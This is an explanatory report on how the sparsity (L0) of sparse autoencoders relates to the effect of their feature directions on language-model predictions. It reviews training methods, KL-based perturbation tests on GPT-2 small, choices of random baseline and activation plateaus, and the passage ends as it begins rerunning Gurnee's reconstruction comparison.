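# How the L0 of sparse autoencoders relates to the effect of their feature directions on model outputs

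## Sparse autoencoders, L0 and how the effect of a direction is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a large set it has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, use SAEs to split activations into parts that a person can examine one at a time. An SAE's L0 is the average number of directions it uses per token (a word or piece of a word). Whoever trains an SAE has to choose its L0, and a lower value means a sparser description.

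An SAE learns to rebuild activations, but the usual training objective doesn't measure what the model does with them afterwards, so it is an open question whether the SAE's directions affect the model's outputs. One way to check is to push an activation along a direction and measure how much the model's next-token predictions change. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) did this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, and found that directions from SAEs with lower L0 changed the predictions more.

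Researchers disagree about what that result means. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that too low an L0 makes an SAE mix correlated features, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports indications that SAEs of both low and high sparsity can steer a model's writing. Feature directions had stronger effects at lower L0 in one experiment on one small model, but later work gives reasons to doubt that stronger effects are better.

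### Activations as sums of directions

GPT-2 small is a transformer, a stack of layers that processes text position by position. At each position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to:

residual stream after a layer = residual stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. If an experimenter adds another vector to this sum, the later layers process it along with the rest.

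The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, and there is little reason to expect any single one to stand for anything. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that no operation on the residual stream singles out its axes, so a concept may lie along any direction. The linear representation hypothesis is that each feature, meaning a concept the model itself represents, has a fixed direction. Under this hypothesis, projecting an activation onto that direction gives the feature's approximate strength, and adding the direction to the activation shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. In an example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the activation at the token "Canada" might be the sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

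A second hypothesis, superposition, is that a model stores many more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, but a space of several hundred dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, and superposition works as long as only a few features are present at once. Neither hypothesis is settled. Barez and colleagues cite counterexamples to the strong claim that all concepts are linear, including features spread over several interacting subspaces, and they treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings.

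### Encoder, decoder and loss

If activations are sparse sums of directions, a network that has to rebuild them from sparse sums might find those directions without anyone labelling them. That is the reasoning behind the SAE. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x,

f(x) = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f(x) + c

The encoder matrix E and the offset b turn x into a list of numbers f(x), and the ReLU function replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry fᵢ(x) belongs to one latent, a learned unit of the SAE, and the latent is active on a token when its entry is above zero. The decoder multiplies each entry by that latent's decoder vector dᵢ, a column of D, and adds up the results to give the rebuilt activation x̂. The full set of decoder vectors is the dictionary, which usually has several times as many vectors as x has dimensions. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*,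 Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) trained dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 latents on the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small. A latent is only a candidate for a feature, so this report distinguishes the two terms. A latent's feature direction is its decoder vector scaled to unit length, dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖.

Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to minimise a loss. In the version in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of working notes from the AI company's interpretability team, the loss for one activation is

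‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which increases with the total amount of latent activity and is weighted by the coefficient λ.

The factor ‖dᵢ‖ prevents the SAE from reducing the penalty just by rescaling its activations and decoder vectors. If the penalty were on fᵢ(x) alone, the SAE could halve every activation and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. Earlier SAEs prevented this by fixing every decoder vector at length one. Anthropic instead lets the lengths vary during training and includes them in the penalty, then rescales the trained SAE so that every decoder vector has length one and the outputs are unchanged.

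### How training sets L0

Training aims to limit the number of active latents, but this number is hard to optimise because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. It stays constant as an activation shrinks, then drops by one when the activation reaches zero. The L1 penalty is a substitute with a usable gradient, but it also weakens the latents that stay active. If the true activation is a times the unit decoder vector of a single latent, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, where f is the latent's activation and λ is the penalty coefficient. For non-negative f, the minimum is at f = a − λ/2 when a is larger than λ/2, and at zero otherwise. The penalty therefore switches weak latents off, as intended, but also makes every latent that stays active λ/2 too weak, an effect researchers call shrinkage.

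L1 training also gives only indirect control over L0. In Anthropic's runs, a λ of 2 produced an L0 of about 82 on a four-layer model's residual stream and about 264 on its MLP activations. Anyone who wants a particular L0 has to try several values of λ.

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) kept the k largest latents on each token, set the rest to zero, and trained on reconstruction error plus a small auxiliary term that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. L0 is then k by construction, and training doesn't shrink the activations, because the loss doesn't penalize their size. But a token that carries almost no information gets as many latents as a complicated one. BatchTopK, introduced by Bussmann and colleagues, lets the number vary by keeping the largest n × k activations across a batch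 of n tokens. With their batch of 4,096 tokens and k = 16, it keeps 65,536 activations. One of their SAEs activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so a token's active latents don't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent a learned threshold θᵢ. Encoder values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, so deciding whether a latent is active no longer interferes with estimating how active it is. The loss adds λ for each active latent, which penalizes L0 directly. Because the jump at the threshold provides no gradient for learning θᵢ, training treats the jump as a steep slope across a narrow window and uses the values inside that window to adjust θᵢ. Whoever trains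 the SAE still chooses λ rather than L0. To target an L0 of 16, 32 and 64, Bussmann and colleagues set λ to 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 for GPT-2 small, and to 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

By 2026, according to Barez and colleagues, the L1 version was used mainly as a baseline. The large public SAE collections use JumpReLU (Gemma Scope, for Google's Gemma models) or TopK (Llama Scope, for Meta's Llama).

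### What a lower L0 costs

With the dictionary size and training method fixed, fewer active latents mean a worse reconstruction, which is called the sparsity–reconstruction trade-off. Anthropic's April 2024 figures illustrate it for three SAEs on the residual stream of a small four-layer model, all with 131,072 latents and the same number of training steps.

| λ | L0 | Total activation per token (L1) | Normalised reconstruction error | Cross-entropy loss recovered |
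|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 30.4 | 0.095 | 0.957 |
| 5 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 0.163 | 0.904 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 0.255 | 0.839 |

From the first row to the last, L0 falls by a factor of about nine and the error grows by a factor of 2.7. Each latent removed also adds more error as L0 falls, from about 0.0014 between the first two rows to about 0.0037 between the last two.

The final column reports how much of the model's predictive ability survives when the experimenter replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction. Predictive ability is measured by cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the model predicts the actual next token less well. A score of zero usually corresponds to the loss when the activations are set to zero. Gao and colleagues criticise this baseline as far too easy to beat, because zeroing the residual stream severely damages the predictions, so even a poor SAE recovers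 most of the loss. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on GPT-4, yet the substitution left GPT-4 with the loss of a model trained on about a tenth of its compute, so a score of 0.839 is much worse than it sounds.

These numbers are old and come from SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on a tiny model, and Anthropic shared them informally. The team also warned that L0 can be unstable. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the error and the L1 by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%. A better position on the trade-off curve also does not always mean a better SAE. Gao and colleagues observe that an SAE with unlimited latents could assign one to every possible activation and reach perfect reconstruction at an L0 of one, but it would reveal no structure.

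### Pushing an activation and measuring the change

Reconstruction scores judge the whole dictionary together. To test a single direction, take an activation x at some layer and replace it with

x + αd

where d is a direction of length one. The number α is the perturbation length, the distance the activation moves. The layers above then run as usual, and the experimenter compares the next-token probabilities before and after.

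The standard measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model originally gave token i the probability pᵢ and now gives it qᵢ, then

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Consider a model with a vocabulary of three tokens that is completing "The ship sailed into the". The probabilities below are invented.

| | harbour | bay | storm | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
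| Short push along direction A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.085 |
| Longer push along direction A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.635 |
| Push along direction B | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.085 |

For the short push along A, the sum is 0.70 ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.30) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.20), or 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 = 0.0851. Each log ratio is weighted by the token's original probability, so a large drop in the probability of a likely token counts for much more than a change in that of a very unlikely one. The order of the two distributions also matters, and swapping them gives 0.092 for the same push. Lee and Heimersheim put the original prediction first, as here, and averaged the KL over many tokens. The effect size of a direction is this mean KL at a given α.

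The last row shows that KL measures how much the model's prediction changes, but not how it changes. Pushing along direction B raises the probability of the model's first choice and pushing along direction A lowers it, yet the short push along A and the push along B have the same KL.

### Ablation, perturbation and steering

Researchers use three different interventions to test a latent's effect. The first, ablation, takes a latent that is active on a given token and sets its activation to zero, which moves the residual stream by −fᵢ(x)dᵢ. In the Anthropic notes, Jack Lindsey ablated latents and also doubled their activations, which moves the stream the same distance in the opposite direction, and recorded how much the model's loss rose. Gao and colleagues ablated latents one at a time to see how many vocabulary entries each one affected. Ablation measures what a latent contributes on a given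 text, and the latent's own activation determines how far the residual stream moves.

Lee and Heimersheim instead pushed activations along the directions of latents that were alive (they activate on other text) but inactive throughout the sequence. Such a push, whose length the experimenter chooses, adds something the context doesn't support. It measures how sensitive the model is to the direction at that length.

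Steering experiments add a direction to the model's activations while it generates text, typically at every position, and a judge then rates the text. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) moved the activation by α·m along the unit decoder vector, where m is a scale such as the latent's maximum activation, and tried six values of α. Another language model rated the text for the presence of the concept, obedience to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a failing rating on any one makes it low. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) also tries several strengths for each latent and keeps the best result. Steering that turns the text into gibberish would have a very large KL and a very poor steering score, which is one reason KL and steering results need not agree.

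The length of the push also affects any comparison between dictionaries of different L0. In Anthropic's table, dividing L1 by L0 gives the average activation of an active latent, assuming the reported L1 is the sum for unit-length decoder vectors. This average is about 0.37 in the densest SAE, 0.58 in the middle one and 1.44 in the sparsest. With fewer latents active, each activates more strongly, so ablating a typical latent in the sparsest SAE moves the residual stream nearly four times as far as in the densest. For very small pushes, KL grows with the square of the length because it starts from a minimum at zero. If that rule held over this range, the sparsest SAE would show an effect about fifteen times larger than the densest even if the model were equally sensitive to both sets of directions.

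Scaling every direction to length one and using the same α for all of them removes this difference, so the test compares only where the directions point. But the latents don't normally act at a common length. An added vector of length 1 would be 2.7 times the average activation in Anthropic's densest SAE and 0.7 times the average in its sparsest. A test at equal lengths could therefore rank the same two dictionaries in the opposite order from a test at the latents' usual lengths.

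## First tests of whether a model responds to autoencoder directions

Shifting a model's activations in almost any direction changes its predictions somewhat, so the effect size of a feature direction means little without a comparison. Researchers made the first such comparisons for SAEs between March and July 2024, all on small models. Much of the later debate has been about the random directions they used as a baseline.

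### Switching latents off and doubling them

A latent can make sense to someone reading the texts that activate it and still match nothing the model uses in its computation. Lindsey tested for this in the April 2024 notes from Anthropic. He trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer, then ablated or doubled each latent on a sample of tokens where it was active. He compared the average rise in loss with the effects of other perturbations, including random ones.

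Rescaling the latents affected the loss significantly more than Lindsey would have expected by chance. He described the feature directions as "high-leverage" in their effect on the model's outputs but called the results preliminary. He also thought his random control was arguably weak. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations, so its directions probably lie in the parts of activation space that matter most, whereas a random direction is spread over the whole space. He therefore added a stronger control.

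Ablation had a much larger effect than doubling. Merely dampening a latent changed the output distribution almost as much as ablating it, according to the summary by Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. This asymmetry complicates the result. Because ablation and doubling are equal and opposite pushes, they would have the same KL if the pushes were very short. The gap therefore suggests that much of the damage came from removing information the text had put there. A random perturbation of equal length removes nothing in particular, so a comparison between it and ablation doesn't isolate the model's sensitivity to the direction. Doubling is closer to a test of sensitivity, and its effect was the weaker one. (Loss can also fall when a helpful latent gets stronger, which KL cannot, so the smaller rise under doubling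 may partly reflect the choice of measure.)

### Replacing an activation with its reconstruction

A few weeks earlier, Gurnee (2024) had tested whole reconstructions instead of single latents in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*. He ran public SAEs for GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens. Each SAE had 24,576 latents, 32 times the number of dimensions in the residual stream. One layer at a time, he replaced every activation x with its reconstruction x̂ and measured the KL divergence. He then replaced x with a random point at the same distance from x as x̂.

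Although both replacements have the same squared reconstruction error, in the residual stream the SAE's version produced a KL 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as the random point did, depending on the layer. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap for attention outputs because an attention SAE reconstructs the output of a single layer, while a residual-stream SAE reconstructs the sum of all earlier layers' outputs.

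Gurnee ruled out two simple causes of the SAE's higher KL. The first was shrinkage, which makes reconstructions too short. When he changed only the length of x to match that of x̂, the KL stayed close to zero, and stretching x̂ to the length of x made its KL slightly higher, so the damage came from the direction of the error. The second was that errors compound across tokens, since an SAE may make related mistakes at neighbouring positions while random errors are independent. But when he replaced the activation at token 32 alone, the SAE's KL at that token was still more than twice that of the random point.

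Individual tokens varied a lot around the average. Gurnee compared the reconstructions of some tokens each with 500 random points. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, and many others did far more. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers too, but the gap was no larger for rare tokens than for common ones.

One possible cause is that the SAE leaves out some features entirely. A sparsity penalty discourages representing anything that is active on nearly every token. Gurnee's example was position in the text, which occupies about 20 dimensions in GPT-2 small, so an accurate reconstruction would need about 20 active latents for position alone. Leaving out a feature removes it completely, whereas random noise disturbs every feature slightly. Later evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. *Decomposing the Dark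 Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports two results that independent random noise would not produce: a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector, and the contexts that larger SAEs reconstruct poorly are mostly the same ones that smaller SAEs do.

A commenter on Gurnee's post took the high KL as tentative evidence in favour of SAEs. The argument assumed that later layers read each feature by projecting the model's activation onto a particular direction, and that small readings have no effect. A random error is nearly perpendicular to all of these directions, so it hardly changes any reading. If an SAE had the right directions but slightly wrong latent activations, its whole error would fall on a few readings and would change the model's output much more. The commenter proposed altering the activations of the active latents, while keeping L0 the same,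 to see whether the result still changed the output more than a random point at the same distance. Gurnee replied that if this explanation were right, nearly every reconstruction should do worse than the random points, but many didn't.

So the same high KL could mean that the SAE had lost important features or that it had found them. Gurnee also suggested that the random points might be an unfair comparison.

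### Why an isotropic random direction is a weak baseline

An isotropic random direction is equally likely to point anywhere in activation space. Real activations vary far more along some directions than along others, and later layers, which were trained only on real activations, may depend much more on the high-variance directions.

Gurnee gave the example of a space with 1,000 dimensions in which activations occupy only 500 and the rest have little effect on the model's output. An isotropic perturbation has, on average, half its squared length in those other 500 dimensions. If KL grows with the square of the length, as it does for very small perturbations, the isotropic perturbation has half the effect of an equally long one within the 500 dimensions that activations occupy. This alone would produce a ratio of two, close to the bottom of Gurnee's range, whether or not the SAE had found any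 features.

Unequal variance can produce a larger gap. For a short push along a unit direction d, and ignoring interactions between axes,

KL ≈ α² Σⱼ sⱼ dⱼ²

where dⱼ is the component of d along axis j and sⱼ is the model's sensitivity to that axis. Take an invented space of 100 axes. Activations have a variance of 100 along ten axes and 1 along the other ninety, and the model's sensitivity is 1 along the ten and 0.1 along the ninety.

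An isotropic direction has on average a hundredth of its squared length on each axis, so the sum averages (10 × 1 + 90 × 0.1)/100 = 0.19. A random direction with the same covariance as the activations has about 92% of its squared length on the ten high-variance axes, so the sum is roughly 0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.93. The second direction is no more meaningful than the first, but its effect is nearly five times as large, which is more than the largest gap Gurnee found.

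Sensitivity also varies between directions in real models. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found differences of up to about 70-fold in KL between the least and most responsive directions they tried. An SAE direction may therefore have a larger effect than an isotropic random one only because it lies where activations vary most. Matching the random directions to the mean and covariance of real activations removes much of this advantage. When Lee and Heimersheim later did this, the SAE errors no longer looked pathologically large, though the comparison still varied by layer.

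### Activation plateaus

In their July 2024 interim report, *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel used random activations with matched mean and covariance from the start. They ran GPT-2 small on ten-token extracts of web text and perturbed the residual stream at the last position, just before the second of the model's twelve layers. They increased the perturbation gradually and recorded the KL at each step. In one version they moved the activation in a straight line, and in another they rotated it at constant length, so that the perturbation was an angle.

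To look for activation plateaus, ranges over which the output hardly responds, they pushed in random directions from real activations and from random vectors with the same mean and covariance. From a real activation, the KL barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves a vector by about two thirds of its own length (2 sin 20° ≈ 0.68). From a random vector, the KL rose at once.

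The experiments started from real activations and pushed them either towards another real activation, from an unrelated text, or towards a random point with matched statistics. The output changed earlier when the push was towards the real activation. Heimersheim called the directions towards real activations "poor man's feature directions", because the difference between two real activations should be a combination of features and can be computed without an SAE. Isotropic random directions had much less effect than the matched ones, so the report used the matched ones as its baseline.

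### The error-correction account

Heimersheim and Mendel had predicted both results from theoretical work on superposition. Features in superposition are only nearly perpendicular, so reading one also picks up a little of the others. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√768, or 0.036. If 100 features are active with a strength of 1 each, the reading for an inactive feature should be zero, but it picks up 100 small contributions of either sign, which typically add up to about 0.036 × √100 = 0.36. This interference is roughly a third of an active feature's reading, which is about 1. A trained model may arrange its directions better than chance would, but some interference remains.

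If each layer computed new features from such readings, the errors would feed into the next layer and grow. The model therefore needs some form of error correction. The simplest is a threshold below which a reading counts as zero, which a ReLU with a negative offset provides.

Thresholds on the feature readings would produce plateaus. A random push of length α changes a typical reading by only about 0.036α, so a short push leaves most readings on the same side of their thresholds, and the next layers remove the disturbance. A push of the same length along one feature's direction changes that feature's reading by the full α, about 28 times as much, and should cross the threshold much sooner. A push towards another real activation falls between these two cases. Heimersheim and Mendel estimated that the difference between two real activations contains a couple of hundred features, half of them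 negative. If 200 features had equal shares, each reading would change by about α/√200, or 0.07α. A single feature direction should therefore end the plateau first, a push towards another real activation later, and a random push last. Heimersheim and Mendel conjectured that the model would be more sensitive to single feature directions than to nearby directions, but they hadn't yet tested SAE directions.

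Some of the evidence fits this account poorly. When Heimersheim fed random directions into an SAE, the number of active latents ranged from 10 to 20,000 and was most often around 30. These counts suggest that a random push is often spread across fewer features than the account assumes, although he doubted that the encoder was the right tool for the question. The account is also limited to features that a push switches on, and leaves out the already active features that it weakens.

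A commenter objected that the results didn't require superposition. Slightly different inputs often call for the same answer, so any model that performs well has to be insensitive to small changes around real activations. If it also uses information along particular directions, changes along those directions will affect its output more than changes along random ones. Heimersheim agreed that the experiment couldn't establish superposition, but replied that the objection didn't explain how the model achieves its insensitivity. He had also found that the difference between the two kinds of direction disappeared when he perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second. The conversion of activations into probabilities therefore can't explain the difference, and the layers in between must contribute. Lindsey's SAE had only one layer above it, so this mechanism could have had little effect in his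 experiment.

In September 2024 Heimersheim added a note to the report saying he was less confident in the result on directions. A push from x towards a target t follows t − x, so it adds the target and also subtracts the original activation, much as ablation removes part of it. When Lee and Heimersheim used directions that didn't contain −x, the gap between real and random targets almost vanished. The plateau result is less affected by this problem because it compares starting points and uses random directions for both.

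### Activations built from latents

If an activation is just a sum of features and an SAE has found them, it should be possible to build a realistic activation by adding up latents. Giglemiani and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small in September 2024, using the same layer and text length as Heimersheim and Mendel. They took the active latents of a real activation, swapped each one for another latent that activates about equally often, and kept the activation strengths. In a more careful version, they also tried to preserve the geometry by choosing replacements whose cosine similarity to the strongest latent matched that in the original activation.

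They pushed real activations towards these synthetic activations and noted where the final layer's activations changed fastest. The table converts their steps of 0.5 into perturbation lengths. The last column gives the largest gap between each cumulative distribution and the distribution for real targets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Target of the push | Mean length at fastest change | Standard deviation | Gap from real targets |
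|---|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Synthetic, with matched frequency and geometry | 21.7 | 6.4 | 0.11 |
| Synthetic, with matched frequency only | 24.8 | 6.6 | 0.28 |
| Random point with matched mean and covariance | 26.2 | 5.1 | 0.45 |

An arbitrary mixture of latents is thus only slightly more effective than a random target, while a mixture with realistic geometry is nearly as effective as a real target. Distance explains part of the difference between the two synthetic versions. Those matched only on frequency lay further from the starting point, and the gap shrank when Giglemiani and colleagues scaled the steps to the distance. All four directions also subtract the original activation, so Heimersheim's doubt about his own result applies here too.

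When Giglemiani and colleagues moved away from synthetic activations in random directions, the model's output began to change sooner than it did from real activations. Matching the geometry of real activations helped, but did not restore the full plateau, the initial range over which the output barely changes. SAE reconstruction error explained very little of the shortfall. A list of active latents and their strengths therefore leaves out something that affects later layers. This means that in tests of single directions, a latent's effect may depend on which other latents are active with it.

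### Plateaus in larger models

Plateaus also occur in models other than GPT-2 small. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that moved gradually from one text's activation after the first layer to another's. The output stayed nearly constant across large regions and changed sharply at their boundaries. Models with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. Plateaus are therefore learned, not produced by the architecture alone. A workshop version, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper*, covers models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and calls the experiments preliminary.

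The existence of plateaus doesn't show that the model treats feature directions differently from others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed a test for that in June 2026, using six open models of roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated activations at an early layer towards a direction A, towards a direction B and towards mixtures of the two. For each they recorded the angle at which the change near the end of the model passed a threshold. They then fitted an exponent p in

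(a/a₀)ᵖ + (b/b₀)ᵖ = 1

where a and b are the components of the push along A and B at the edge of the plateau, and a₀ and b₀ are the lengths at which A alone and B alone reach it. Dividing by a₀ and b₀ removes the overall strength of each direction, so a high-variance direction gains no advantage merely from having a large effect.

If p is 2 and the model is equally sensitive to A and B, only the total length of the push matters, so an even mixture reaches the edge at the same length as either direction alone. If p is above 2, the mixture needs a longer push to reach it, as the error-correction account predicts when A and B are features. A response with p = 2 can single out at most as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions, which is too few for a model in superposition. Very short pushes follow the square rule, where p = 2, so evidence for a higher exponent has to come from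 longer pushes.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found an exponent p of about 2.3 for contrastive directions. They built each one by averaging the difference in activations over at least 30 pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". SAE directions also gave values above 2, but smaller than those for contrastive directions. Isotropic random directions and principal components, the axes along which activations vary most, both gave about 2. High variance alone therefore doesn't seem to raise the exponent. Because the comparison with principal components tests this, it is a better control than the isotropic comparisons of 2024.

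However, the exponent p is only slightly above 2. If the model is equally sensitive to two directions, a perturbation along an even mixture of them must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as one along either direction alone to have the same effect. At p = 2.3 that is less than 5% longer, compared with 41% if only the larger component counted. The SAE evidence comes from the 33 most active latents of a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B, so it cannot show whether the exponent changes with L0.

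## The GPT-2 experiment comparing feature directions at different L0

None of the early tests compared SAEs of different L0 at the same layer, so they couldn't show whether sparsity affects how strongly a model responds to an SAE's directions. Lee and Heimersheim made that comparison in a short paper for two NeurIPS 2024 workshops. They first had to find a fair baseline, because isotropic random directions were too weak and the matched directions that Heimersheim and Mendel had used instead all subtracted the original activation.

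### The SAEs and the perturbations

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained the SAEs used in the main comparison for their earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. The relevant ones are local SAEs, which learn only to reconstruct the activations of their own layer. They had an L1 penalty and decoder vectors of length one. Each started with 46,080 latents, 60 for every dimension of the residual stream, and was trained on about 410 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Braun and colleagues varied L0 by changing the penalty coefficient λ, which also changed other properties of the SAEs. The table gives their figures for two local SAEs at layer 6.

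| λ | L0 | Alive latents | Rise in the model's loss with the reconstruction inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69.4 | about 26,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | 42.8 | about 21,000 | 0.228 |

A latent counts as alive if it activated at least once in a sample of 500,000 tokens. GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.139 on the same evaluation text. The sparser dictionaries in the experiment preserve GPT-2's predictions less well. Inserting the denser SAE's reconstruction lowers the probability that the model gives to the correct next token by about 13% (as a geometric mean), and inserting the sparser one's lowers it by about 20%. Braun and colleagues note that the loss starts to increase dramatically at an L0 of about 50. In their closer comparisons, Lee and Heimersheim used a local SAE with an L0 of 30.9, well below that point.

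Lee and Heimersheim perturbed the residual stream just before layer 6 (counting from zero), which left six of the twelve layers to process the change. They perturbed every position in 16,000 OpenWebText sequences of 128 tokens, about 2 million tokens, whereas Heimersheim and Mendel had perturbed only the last position of ten-token extracts. When every position is perturbed, the KL at a token can also reflect perturbations at earlier positions, because attention carries information forward.

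The perturbation length α ran from 0 to 101. Two real activations at this layer are 81.59 apart on average, so the longest perturbations move an activation further than the typical distance between two tokens' activations. They are also much longer than anything a single latent normally contributes. If activations lie about 81.59/√2, or 58, from their mean, and 31 equally strong and roughly perpendicular latents make up that distance, each latent has an activation of about 58/√31, or 10. Real latents vary widely in strength, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that the first tenth or so of the range is most relevant to how the model normally uses a latent.

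They averaged the KL over all tokens at each length, assuming that more functionally important directions cause a larger change on average. The forum version, which Lee posted as Daniel (2024), also measures the distance between the original and perturbed activations after the last layer. For short perturbations this distance grows in proportion to α, which made it more predictable than KL.

To test a dictionary, Lee and Heimersheim picked a random latent that was alive but inactive throughout the 128-token sequence, and pushed the activation along that latent's feature direction. This rule favours latents that rarely activate. If activations are independent across tokens, a latent that activates on 5% of tokens stays inactive for a whole sequence with probability 0.95¹²⁸, or about 1 in 700. In the SAE with an L0 of 69.4, the average alive latent activates on 69.4/26,000, or 0.27%, of tokens,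 and stays inactive for a whole sequence 71% of the time. The main result is therefore weak evidence about latents that activate often.

### Five baseline directions

Lee and Heimersheim compared five kinds of baseline direction, all scaled to length one. In the table, x is the activation they perturb. The vectors x′, x₁ and x₂ are real activations from elsewhere in the 2 million tokens, and r, r₁ and r₂ are random vectors from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations.

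| Baseline | Vector before scaling | Subtracts the original activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | A random vector with equal variance on every axis | No |
| Cov-random difference | r − x | Yes |
| Real difference | x′ − x | Yes |
| Cov-random mixture | r₁ − r₂ | No |
| Real mixture | x₁ − x₂ | No |

The two "difference" baselines are the ones from Heimersheim and Mendel, who pushed activations towards a target. If the target x′ lies at a distance D from x, a push of length α gives

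x + α(x′ − x)/D = (1 − α/D) x + (α/D) x′

The push therefore scales down the original activation x as it adds in the target x′. At the average distance between them, 81.59, a push of 20 removes about a quarter of x, a push of 41 removes about half, and a push of 101 goes past x′ and leaves x with a coefficient of −0.24. When x and x′ are unrelated, about half of the squared length of x′ − x comes from removing what is specific to the current token. A push along an inactive latent's feature direction only adds to x, whose coefficient stays at one.

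Lee and Heimersheim found that the cov-random difference had a larger effect than the cov-random mixture, and that the real difference had a larger effect than the real mixture. A rerun of the baseline comparison on 15 million tokens gave the same result. The forum version reports the same trend for perturbations at layer 2, although the gap there was minimal when Lee measured it by distance after the last layer. Lee and Heimersheim connect this finding with the gap Lindsey saw between ablating latents and doubling them.

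A mixture direction avoids the subtraction because neither of its two vectors depends on x. It takes two vectors because all activations share a common offset, which would dominate a direction made from just one. Under the linear representation hypothesis an activation is roughly

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is the offset, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ(x) is its strength. Subtracting one activation from another cancels b:

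x₁ − x₂ ≈ Σᵢ [fᵢ(x₁) − fᵢ(x₂)] dᵢ

The result combines feature directions, but those from x₂ have a negative sign. Lee and Heimersheim don't expect these negative features to be as meaningful to the model. For the random vectors, r₁ − r₂ has a mean of zero and twice the covariance of real activations, and scaling to length one removes the factor of two. A cov-random mixture is thus a random direction whose component along each axis is typically proportional in size to how much real activations vary along that axis.

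As expected, the cov-random mixture had a larger effect than isotropic random directions. Real vectors had a larger effect than random ones with the difference directions, as in Heimersheim and Mendel's report, but the gap was minimal with the mixtures, which was less expected. Lee and Heimersheim conclude that subtracting x influenced the earlier finding.

Both difference directions contain −x, so subtraction alone can't explain the whole gap between them. The gap may arise because a push towards x′ ends, at α = D, at an activation that the model produces for some other text, with its own next-token prediction, while a push towards r ends at a point that may not resemble the activation for any text. Mixture directions don't lead to either kind of endpoint, so they test sensitivity to the direction more cleanly.

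The two mixtures had nearly the same mean KL, which also counts against the error-correction account. Under that account, a difference between real activations should end the plateau sooner than a random direction with the same covariance. The negative half of the features may weaken the effect, but the result provides little evidence that real activations give more sensitive directions than random ones with the same covariance.

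Lee and Heimersheim acknowledge that even the cov-random mixture isn't an ideal baseline, because real activations are probably more clustered than a normal distribution. It also shows only the effect of a direction with no particular meaning. In the forum version, Lee says it would help to have a "positive" baseline, a direction known to represent a true feature, so that SAE directions could be placed between the two.

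### Gurnee's gap under the new baseline

Lee and Heimersheim then reran Gurnee's comparison between an SAE's reconstruction and an isotropic random point at the same distance from the original activation. They added points at that distance along the two mixture directions.

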